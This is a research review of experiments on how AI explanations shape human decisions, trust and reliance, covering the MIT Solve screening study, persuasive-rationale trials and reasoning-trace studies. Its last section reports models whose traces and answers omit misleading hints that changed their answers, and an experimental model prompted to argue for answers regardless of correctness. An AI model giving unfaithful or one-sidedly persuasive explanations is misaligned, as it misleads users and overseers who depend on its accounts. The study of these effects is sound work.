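# How different kinds of AI explanation affect human decisions and trust

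## What an explanation can contain and how its effects are measured

Many AI systems give advice that a person can accept or reject. For example, a program scores a loan application and a bank officer decides whether to approve it, or a model flags a shadow on an X-ray and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. An explanation is whatever the system shows, besides the advice itself, to help the person make sense of that advice. Early expert systems, which were rule-based programs, explained a conclusion by printing the chain of rules behind it. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) reviewed 217 studies of advice-giving systems and identified nine purposes that designers had for explanations. These include helping users make good decisions, increasing their confidence in the system, and convincing them to try or buy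 something. Such purposes can conflict, since a persuasive explanation may also convince people to follow bad advice. We therefore need to specify what an explanation contains and which of its effects matters before we can judge whether it works.

The printed rule chains were hard for non-experts to follow. Language models now write explanations in ordinary prose that can cover almost any aspect of a decision, such as the reasons for it, the steps that carry it out, or the priorities behind it.

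### Reasons, plans and values

Suppose a small clinic must replace its scanner and asks an AI assistant which of two models to buy. If the assistant recommends scanner B and adds nothing else, the clinic's manager has a bare recommendation, which is also what the comparison group usually sees in experiments on explanations.

The assistant might add that B costs less to repair than A. That is a rationale, an explanation that gives reasons for one recommendation or answer. This one supports choosing B over A, and the manager can check it against the two service contracts.

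Getting a scanner takes several steps, so the assistant may also advise the clinic to lease the machine first and buy it once a grant has arrived, because buying it before then would exceed the March budget. This is a plan justification, which explains why a sequence of steps is feasible or better than another sequence. It doesn't depend on repair costs, and it applies equally to scanners A and B if they have the same price.

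The assistant could also tell the manager that it gives waiting times more weight than cost. This is a value disclosure, a statement of the values or priorities that a system weighs, or that its makers present it as weighing. The disclosure alone does not favour either scanner or any particular order of payment. To choose a scanner based on this priority, the manager also needs a fact such as how many patients each machine can take in a day.

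A rationale, a plan justification and a value disclosure answer different questions, so an assistant can give any one of them alone or combine them, and the combination sometimes reveals something that no single one would. A manager who reads that the assistant puts waiting times first, but recommended B for its repair costs, has good reason to ask why waiting times didn't decide the choice. Perhaps both machines handle the same number of patients and cost broke the tie. Or perhaps the stated priority had no influence on the recommendation, in which case the value disclosure was not faithful. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the system's output. An explanation can be true without being faithful, since B may really cost less to repair even though the model picked it for another reason, such as how often its name occurs in the training data. The manager can look up a repair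 contract or a March budget, but no document in the clinic records how the assistant weighed one aim against another.

Older research covers these kinds of explanation unevenly. Most of the content Nunes and Jannach found in 217 studies would count as rationale, such as lists of an option's pros and cons or of the features that decided the outcome. They reviewed only systems that choose from a limited set of options, so their review includes little about justifying plans. The closest item in their scheme to value disclosure is an account of how much weight each feature carried. They group it with information about the user's own preferences and inputs, whereas a value disclosure describes the system's priorities.

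### The formats that earlier experiments tested

Researchers have mostly sorted explanations by the form of the evidence instead. A feature-based explanation shows how much each input counted towards the output, for instance that repair cost counted most and purchase price second. An example-based explanation shows similar cases with known outcomes, such as how the machines fared at four clinics of the same size that bought B. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, for example that the assistant would have recommended A if A's service contract had cost 4,000 euros less a year. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, illustrates this with a refused applicant who would have got the loan if their income had been $10,000 higher.

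The two ways of sorting explanations cut across each other. All the scanner examples in the last paragraph explain a single recommendation, so they serve as rationales in different formats. A counterfactual can also support a plan, as in "buying first would have been fine if the grant had come in February."

Feature-based explanations are studied most often. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found them to be the most common type in its field, while only 14 studies used examples and 8 used counterfactuals. This imbalance matters because the formats seem to have different effects. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people judge eight loan applications with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with advice and one of four types of explanation (feature-based, example-based,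 counterfactual or rule-based). Feature-based explanations did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of AI assistance did. Counterfactuals raised accuracy, although participants found them less understandable.

An earlier experiment, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), points to example-based explanations as the most effective instead. People who received them outperformed the AI working alone, while feature-based explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. The two studies' results agree only in that feature weights were disappointing. General conclusions about explanations drawn from feature-based displays are weak evidence about written rationales, and even weaker evidence about justified plans or stated priorities.

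### Decision quality, trust, reliance and sociability

Decision quality is how good a person's final decision is by a standard independent of the AI's advice. Most experiments measure it as accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. The standard must be independent because if experimenters scored decisions by their agreement with the AI, every acceptance of its advice would count as a success. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Where there is none, the measure does not apply, and experimenters must look at other effects.

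Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, what the person does with the system's advice, such as accepting it, adjusting towards it or rejecting it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best available option, or may trust the adviser in general but think a particular piece of advice is mistaken. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, so Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

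In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers on a trust scale correlated with how often they followed the AI's recommendation at r = .425. The answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour (r² ≈ .18), so a trust questionnaire alone gives limited information about reliance.

In *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies from 2016 to 2019 and found that 15 of them evaluated how trustworthy the model seemed to users. One experiment in their review detected little difference in trust between real explanations and placebo ones, so a rise in trust may not mean that an explanation has informed people. Measurement has since improved. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 experiments with objective measures of whether people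 relied on the right advice, most published between 2023 and 2025.

Perceived sociability is how far a person sees the system as able to behave socially, for example by being pleasant to interact with. Researchers also measure it with questionnaires, and it concerns the system's manner more than its competence.

These four measures can change in different directions. Suppose the assistant in the clinic example tells the manager in a friendly tone that it weighs waiting times above cost. She likes the openness and rates the assistant as more pleasant and more trustworthy than before. But her clinic has almost no queue and very little money. The assistant's priority differs from hers, so she rejects its recommendation and buys A. Sociability and trust have gone up while reliance has gone down. Decision quality depends on what the two scanners would have cost the clinic over their lifetimes.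 If A breaks down every winter, for example, she has made a worse decision.

### The four outcomes and the accuracy of the team

When a person accepts right advice from an AI, the decision is correct. Rejecting right advice is underreliance, and accepting wrong advice is overreliance. Error recovery means rejecting wrong advice and reaching the right answer. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. With more options, a person can reject one wrong answer and pick another, which is failed recovery rather than overreliance.

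Only two of the outcomes end in a correct decision, so the accuracy of the person and the AI together follows directly. Let p be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is right. Then

team accuracy = p × (acceptance of correct advice) + (1 − p) × (error recovery)

where the acceptance rate is a share of the cases with right advice and the recovery rate a share of the cases with wrong advice.

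Suppose a group of clinic managers faces 100 yes-or-no purchasing questions, and the assistant is right on 80 of them (p = 0.8). When the assistant gives recommendations without rationales, the managers accept 70% of the right advice and recover from 50% of the wrong advice. When it adds rationales, they accept 90% of the right advice but recover from only 20% of the wrong advice.

| Outcome, out of 100 decisions | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
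|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected and corrected (error recovery) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 76 |

The rationales raise accuracy from 66% to 76%, but the managers now catch only 4 of the assistant's 20 errors, down from 10. Reporting accuracy alone would favour the rationales and hide this loss. The rationales raise acceptance of correct advice by 20 percentage points and lower recovery from wrong advice by 30 points, so their net effect on accuracy depends on p, the share of cases in which the assistant is right. The two effects cancel out at p = 0.6. At p = 0.5, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 60% to 55%.

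In this literature, discrimination is how much more often a person accepts correct advice than incorrect advice. It fell in the example. The managers at first accepted 70% of correct advice and 50% of incorrect advice, a gap of 20 percentage points. With rationales, they accepted 90% and 80%, a gap of 10 points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction between how often someone follows advice and how well that person tells one case from another.

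Discrimination between correct and incorrect advice matters because people can become more accurate without it. Schoeffer and colleagues derive a formula for the expected accuracy of a person who accepts a share A of all advice, regardless of whether it is right. In a yes-or-no task, it is (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A, where p is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right more than half the time, expected accuracy rises with A, so any explanation that makes such a person accept more advice also makes them more accurate. At p = 0.75, each percentage point increase in A adds half a percentage point of expected accuracy.

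A recent experiment comes close to this pattern. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on exactly 75% of them. One group saw a single verdict. At the other extreme, a group saw that verdict together with separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, each with a written explanation. The richer display went with higher acceptance of correct advice (77.4% against 67.8%) and less frequent rejection of wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Put into the formula, these rates give the accuracies that the researchers report:

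- single verdict: 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%
- full display: 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%

Discrimination barely differed, at 11.6 points with the single verdict and 12.8 with the full display. Most of the accuracy gain is what one would expect if people had just agreed with the AI more often.

However, the differences between groups in rejecting wrong advice were small enough to be chance when the researchers tested all four conditions together. The written explanations also do not seem to be the main reason participants rejected less wrong advice. Across the experiment, they raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference well within chance. Showing the separate verdicts had a clearer effect, lowering rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. A participant who accepted all the advice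 would have scored 75%, better than any of the groups. Underreliance caused more errors than overreliance, since about two thirds of participants' rejections were of correct advice.

Equal gains in accuracy can hide opposite changes in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who accept half of its advice at random, which makes them right half the time. One explanation lowers acceptance to 30%, and all the advice people still accept is correct, so they catch every error the AI makes. Another raises acceptance to 90%, and the 10% people reject is all correct advice, so they catch none of the errors. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases.

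Schoeffer and colleagues use "overreliance" to describe a person's overall rate of acceptance, so someone overrelies if they accept advice more often than the AI is right. By that definition, the clinic managers who saw bare recommendations underrelied, because they accepted 66 pieces of advice when 80 were right. But they also accepted wrong advice ten times, which counts as overreliance when each case is judged separately.

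People can accept advice without being influenced by it. A manager who had already chosen scanner B before the assistant recommended it, for example, didn't need the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards, and count only the cases in which the first decision differed from the advice. This shows how often people correct a mistake after right advice, and how often they abandon a correct answer after wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions don't include this first step. People who have committed themselves to an answer may also be reluctant to change it.

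## Written rationales in the screening of health projects

Researchers cannot calculate how accurately organisations first sort applications for grants or prizes, because there are no right answers at that stage. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that backs start-ups working on social problems, received more than 2,200 applications in 2024. Its staff usually reject about half in a first screening and send the rest to outside judges. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment there that tested whether advice from a language model changes the first screening, and what a written rationale adds.

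The study used 48 projects drawn at random from the 531 entered for an MIT Solve challenge on fair access to health care. MIT Solve's screeners reject any project that fails one or more of five criteria. Three of these, which the staff regard as objective, are whether the team has at least a prototype, whether the project addresses the challenge, and whether it depends on technology. The staff regard the other two as subjective. These are whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether the project is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

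GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, assessed every project on each criterion and wrote a rationale of around 200 words each time. It was instructed to pass only projects that clearly met the criterion. It also estimated the probability that the project met the criterion, as a percentage. The researchers set the pass mark at 75%, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary", because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. GPT-4 recommended 20 of the 48 projects and rejected the other 28.

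The 228 evaluators were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 community screeners, mostly business undergraduates. Each worked in two of three conditions, in random order: no AI advice, a recommendation alone ("black box AI"), or a recommendation with rationales ("narrative AI"). In every condition evaluators could open the full application and an AI-written summary of it, so the experiment measures the effect of advice rather than of AI help in general. A timer counted down two and a half minutes per project. The evaluators made 3,002 pass-or-fail decisions.

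### Agreement with the AI

Evaluators who saw no advice made the same decision as GPT-4 in 54% of cases. Agreement was 73% among those who saw only a recommendation and 75% among those who also saw a rationale. Most of the compliance in this experiment therefore came from the recommendation itself, which accounts for 19 of the 21 percentage points by which agreement rose.

The rationales had a larger effect for one type of advice. The table shows the share of projects that evaluators passed for each GPT-4 recommendation.

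| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI advice | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

When GPT-4 rejected a project on subjective grounds, evaluators who saw its rationale were 11.5 percentage points less likely to pass the project than those who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.006). For the other two types of advice, the rationale made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that evaluators can check the application for a prototype, but they can't look up whether the project deserves a reviewer's time.

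Expertise did not clearly protect screeners from being swayed by GPT-4. Experts and community screeners responded similarly when it recommended rejection. When it recommended a pass and gave its rationale, this raised the pass rate by about 16 percentage points among community screeners but only 3 among experts.

These results don't show that the evaluators who agreed more with GPT-4 made better decisions. The researchers had made GPT-4 strict, while people without advice passed 68% of projects. In interviews, screeners said they often gave a project the benefit of the doubt when they saw no clear reason to reject it. The pass rate fell to 62% with bare recommendations and 57% with rationales, which was closer to what MIT Solve had capacity for but doesn't show that evaluators were rejecting the right projects.

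### Quality without a known right answer

Lane and colleagues collected ratings from MIT Solve judges, each of whom scored six randomly assigned projects on fit with the challenge, innovation, feasibility and potential impact. The researchers averaged the scores for each project and compared the projects that evaluators passed with those they rejected. If screening works, the passed projects should score higher, and better screening should widen the gap.

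This table shows the gap in average score between passed and rejected projects, calculated from the regression results in the 2024 paper.

| Judges' rating | No AI advice | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.145 | 0.287 | 0.268 |
| Innovativeness | 0.153 | 0.371 | 0.306 |
| Feasibility | 0.261 | 0.423 | 0.444 |
| Impact | 0.206 | 0.355 | 0.290 |

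Both kinds of advice widened the gap on all four ratings, although the improvement in impact with rationales was only marginally significant. The paper concludes that bare recommendations led to better selection than rationales did, but its data support this only weakly. The largest difference between the two AI conditions is 0.065 points, while the standard errors on the estimated effects are about 0.05, and rationales did slightly better on feasibility. The 3,002 decisions also reuse the scores of the same 48 projects, so they provide less information about quality than decisions on 3,002 different projects would. In the 2024 results, adding rationales brought no clear improvement over bare recommendations.

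Published accounts of the experiment have changed over time. *The Future of Decision-Making*, an early summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, described the rationales as particularly effective because evaluators followed them more on subjective criteria. By August 2025 the working paper had a new title that referred to a "human-AI oversight paradox". Its abstract, reposted by the blog Ethical Psychology (2025), reported that evaluators with AI advice were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), shortened this to "19%". Percentage points are the better unit, since a rise from 54% to 73% is a relative increase of about 35%. Both versions compare AI advice of either kind with no advice, so the figure does not measure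 what the rationales added.

The agreement rates seem stable across versions. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the latest version by the technology consultancy Okoone, gives the same 54% without advice and roughly 75% in both AI conditions. The conclusion about decision quality has changed more. In 2025 the authors reported that both AI conditions outperformed evaluators working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer conclusion that "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". The measure of quality also changed. According to Okoone, the latest version classifies each decision as correct or incorrect against the judgement of four experts, whereas the 2024 analysis compared average ratings. Misjudging a borderline project barely affects an average but counts as a full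 error under a pass-or-fail standard, so the new benchmark may explain part of the change. Rationales did not produce better decisions overall than bare recommendations in any version.

### Useful overrides

In this study, a "productive override" is a case in which an evaluator correctly goes against the AI's advice. In a pass-or-fail task, this is the same as error recovery. The most important cases are those in which GPT-4 recommended rejecting a good project, because a project that fails the first screening never reaches the judges.

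In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi said that when GPT-4 rejected a project that experts rated highly, evaluators overrode it 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, and 40% of the time if they also saw a rationale. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each project independently, and they meet if they disagree. If each independently accepts mistaken rejections at the corresponding rates of 20% and 60%, the chance that both accept one rises from 4% (0.2 × 0.2) without rationales to 36% (0.6 × 0.6) with them. In those cases, they would have no disagreement to prompt a meeting.

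However, a fall this large probably comes from a small number of projects. In the 2024 data, evaluators overrode 40% of all GPT-4's rejections with a bare recommendation and 35% with a rationale. A 40-point fall on mistaken rejections would account for that whole 5-point difference if they made up one eighth of the total, which is three or four of the 28 rejected projects. If there were more of them, rationales must have made evaluators override correct rejections more often. Okoone's summary suggests the opposite, since evaluators given rationales advanced fewer projects that the experts would have rejected. A larger set of mistaken rejections could show whether rationales generally halve how often evaluators correct the AI's errors, or whether GPT-4 happened to write convincing arguments against a few good projects.

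### Persuasive text as a shortcut

Lane and colleagues propose that evaluators under a heavy workload use a fluent, coherent rationale as a shortcut, judging whether the argument sounds right instead of checking the application. Wright quotes their conclusion that rationales suppress useful overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A rationale can have this effect even if it is not faithful. Lane and colleagues describe GPT-4's rationales as plausible text that need not reveal how the model reached its recommendation.

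Some of the evidence comes from the rationales' wording. The 2025 version reports that evaluators' agreement with the AI depended on how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent across the five criteria. But the researchers did not assign persuasiveness at random, so evaluators might have agreed with a persuasive rationale because the case was clear. For example, a project with an obvious flaw is easy to argue against and also deserves rejection.

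The time that evaluators spent on each project is consistent with their using the rationales as a shortcut. In the 2024 data, evaluators who saw rationales took about as long as those without AI advice. Reading all five rationales, at around 200 words each, would take about four minutes at an ordinary pace, which is longer than the timer allowed for the whole decision. Any time evaluators spent on the rationales must have left less for something else, most likely the application.

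The records of mouse clicks are harder to interpret. Lane and colleagues treat clicks as a sign of engagement and report that evaluators who saw rationales and clicked more were more likely to override GPT-4's objective rejections, but their coefficients do not show this. Among evaluators without AI advice, more clicking was associated with fewer passes (a coefficient of −0.394 on the logarithm of clicks). For those with rationales, the coefficient is 0.285 higher, or −0.109, so more clicking was still associated with more rejections, but less strongly. The direction of causation is also unclear, since an evaluator may click more because a project already looks doubtful.

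Workload is the least tested part of the explanation. Every condition had the same timer, so the experiment can't show that evaluators would have relied less on the rationales with more time. A direct test would give some evaluators two and a half minutes per project and others ten.

### An experiment that varied persuasiveness

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, randomly assigned how persuasive the LLM explanations were. They recruited 320 people online for prediction tasks with known answers. Half predicted whether a person in census data earned more than a given income, and the other half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

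All participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Its predictions were right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the dataset and prompt. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw a rationale, which GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once it was complete. The rationales were similar in length and reading difficulty, so neither is likely to explain differences between the groups.

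The researchers preregistered predictions that more persuasive rationales would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but neither pattern appeared. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), and the rationales did not noticeably affect how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy. Reliance did differ (p = 0.03), but the neutral rationales produced the clearest increase, with people following the AI significantly more often than when they saw only its prediction. The somewhat persuasive rationales had a similar effect that was not significant, and reliance declined with the extreme ones.

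An ordinary explanation increased reliance, and stronger rhetoric did not increase it further. Perhaps people respond to being given a coherent reason and become suspicious when the language is too forceful. The extreme rationales used exaggerated and manipulative wording, so the experiment did not test the effect of a stronger argument in a sober tone.

In an exploratory analysis, which they had not registered in advance, the researchers compared reliance on correct and incorrect predictions. When participants saw only the prediction, they followed the AI noticeably more when it was right than when it was wrong. With rationales, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. Wrong predictions accounted for much of the overall increase in reliance, and participants seem to have become worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

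Even so, accuracy did not necessarily fall. If the AI is right 70% of the time, accepting both correct and wrong advice 5 percentage points more often would raise accuracy by 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). The experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size, because with 80 participants per style of advice making 20 decisions each, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two groups is roughly 1.6 points. The lack of a significant change is therefore consistent with a small benefit or a small harm.

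Two other findings were also exploratory. Participants took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive rationales, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared. They therefore do not seem to have used the rationales as a shortcut, at least in this style. Of the participants who saw bare predictions, 30% were more accurate than the AI, as were 31% of those who saw neutral rationales, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups, but this difference was not statistically significant.

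### Other tasks and newer models

Both experiments showed that a rationale can increase reliance without clearly improving decisions, but they cover few situations. At MIT Solve, the AI was much stricter than the people it advised, so there were many disagreements in which a rationale could change someone's mind. Lane and colleagues note that the effects may differ where people and AI initially agree more or less often. DHInsights (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images. In some situations, adding explanations to the AI's advice appeared to do more harm than good.

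GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also old models by late 2026. Marusich and colleagues ran their prompts on newer models and compared the output with the original rationales. They expect people would respond in much the same way, but did not show the new rationales to participants. Better models may not help much in their tasks, because facts about a student's home life and study habits limit how well anyone can predict a grade. In tasks where newer models make fewer errors, the same rise in reliance would be more likely to improve accuracy.

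## Reasoning traces and one-sided rationales when users cannot check the answer

MIT Solve's screeners could open the application whenever they doubted a rationale. Many people who consult an AI have no such source to check, for instance when they ask it to solve an equation they couldn't solve themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam of the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but few were likely to solve the problems alone. Palod and colleagues wanted to remove checking from the comparison because people who can work out an answer may ignore the explanation, and because one theory holds that explanations help mainly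 by making advice easier to check.

The answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes a reasoning trace before it answers. A reasoning trace is intermediate text that reads like someone working through the problem. The 125 participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw a different display:

- **Answer only:** the problem and R1's answer, which makes this the bare recommendation.
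- **Reasoning trace:** R1's full trace as well as its answer.
- **Trace summary:** a summary of under 250 words by another model, GPT-4o-mini. Palod and colleagues included it because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like a summary instead of the raw trace.
- **Argument for the answer:** a one-sided rationale by a third model, DeepSeek V3, which had instructions to explain why the answer was correct whether or not it was.
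- **Arguments for and against:** a two-sided explanation by the same model, with up to 250 words on each side.

Each participant judged whether eight answers were correct, and four of the eight were wrong. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

### False trust and discrimination

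Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and people accept a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, then

false trust = (1 − p) × b / [(1 − p) × b + p × a]

With p = 0.5, as here, this reduces to b / (a + b). Unlike the rate of overreliance, which is b, the measure also depends on how often the AI is right. People who saw the trace had a false trust of 42%. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, and people had accepted its right answers and its wrong answers at the same rates as they did here, their false trust would have been 7%.

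The table gives the published rates. The "difference" column is calculated from the two columns before it and measures discrimination, which the paper does not report in this form.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% | 41.9% |
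| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, adding a reasoning trace to the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 6 points to 21, the same gap as with a two-sided explanation, which gives arguments for and against the answer. For the trace, these results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers regardless of correctness. Nor do they support its claim that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

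The trace and the two-sided explanation tie on discrimination because they tied for the highest accuracy reported in the paper. When half the answers are right, accuracy is (a + 1 − b) / 2, so discrimination is always twice the accuracy minus one. Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for accuracy and recall (the share of right answers accepted). Those figures imply that people accepted about 53% of wrong answers with the answer only, 58% with the one-sided argument, 55% with the trace and 47% with both sides. On those figures, the trace raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 2 points over the answer alone, but it still ties with the two-sided explanation on discrimination.

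The paper's introduction also reports that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in the paper's figures, false trust was highest with the answer alone. The criticism applies best to the one-sided argument, which led people to accept the most wrong answers. However, it increased acceptance of right answers more than it increased acceptance of wrong ones.

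Participants accepted 64.5% of all answers with the trace and 57.3% with arguments on both sides. They also accepted 57.3% when they saw the answer alone, so the two-sided explanation changed which answers they accepted but not how many. Which explanation is preferable depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with both sides. The two-sided explanation would suit a task in which acting on a wrong answer does far more damage than ignoring a right one.

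### The uncertainty in about 100 judgements

Each acceptance rate in the table is based on about 100 judgements, from 25 people who each judged four right or four wrong answers. (The percentages for two of the groups fit 96 judgements better, as if one person's data were missing.) For a rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. Palod and colleagues report intervals for the acceptance of wrong answers of 44% to 63% with the trace and 37% to 57% with both sides.

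Discrimination is a difference between two such rates, so it is less certain than either, and a comparison of discrimination between displays is less certain again. Treating the judgements as independent, which is only roughly true because each person made eight, the approximate 95% intervals are:

- trace compared with answer only: 15 points better, from 4 worse to 34 better
- both sides compared with answer only: 15 points better, from 5 worse to 34 better
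- trace compared with both sides: equal, give or take 19 points

The data therefore give no reason to rank either the trace or the two-sided explanation above the other, but they don't establish that the two are equally good.

A regression that allows for differences between participants and between problems gives somewhat firmer results. The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer only than with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032), although a plain comparison of the two accuracies is compatible with no difference. The odds were about the same with the trace as with the two-sided explanation (odds ratio 1.01), so if the regression is evidence that two-sided explanations help, it is also evidence that traces help about as much. In the same regression, when the AI was wrong, the odds of accepting its answer were 1.7 times as high with only the argument for it as with both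 sides (p = 0.017), which is the experiment's best evidence for adding the case against.

It is less clear why the case against would help. In the example Palod and colleagues print, R1's answer is correct, and the arguments against it are mostly about mistakes R1 could have made, such as a sign error in one step of an integral. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether R1 made that mistake. Perhaps such objections are more specific when the answer is wrong, or perhaps any objection makes people look more carefully.

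### What made a trace useful

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83% of the one-sided arguments, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. The trace is the only one of these texts that R1 wrote while producing the answer. DeepSeek V3, which had no part in finding the answers, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards.

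The ratings also suggest how people got some use out of the traces. Based on counts recovered from the published percentages, participants who rated a trace as helpful accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 53% of right answers and only 22% of wrong ones. Some traces for wrong answers may have looked confused, which gave readers a reason to reject the answer. A polished argument would hide that confusion. But participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

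Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem. For problems they said they could not solve, accuracy was 47% with the answer only, 51% with the one-sided argument, and 57% to 59% with the other three displays. These subgroups are even smaller than the full groups, but the results don't suggest that two-sided explanations have a special advantage for people who cannot solve the problem themselves.

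### Why a trace may not be faithful

A language model writes its reasoning trace and its answer one small piece of text at a time, computing each piece from all the text so far. The trace can therefore affect the answer, but the answer can also depend on factors the trace leaves out.

Researchers test whether a reasoning trace leaves out influences on the answer by planting a misleading hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model then switches to B, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful trace would mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 40% to 90% of influenced answers, depending on the model. The overall rate for hints about a professor's opinion was 54%. These rates are approximate, because three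 automatic methods of classifying the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

The final answer, which is the text users normally see, leaves out more than the trace does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55% of cases, the trace contained words related to the hint and the answer did not, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. In another 12%, neither contained such words. The 55% figure varied widely by model, from 20% to 95%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 24%. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" or "source", which can miss a paraphrase or pick up an unrelated use. Even so, a user who reads only the final answer is likely to miss influences that the trace reveals.

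A trace can also continue after the answer is effectively settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and another large model from their internal activity partway through a trace. They compared these predictions with those of a separate language model that saw only the text so far. On fairly easy knowledge questions, the classifiers could predict R1's answer much earlier in the trace than the separate model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two sets of predictions improved at nearly the same rate. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that several families of models often reach a stable answer in a single step well before the trace ends. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

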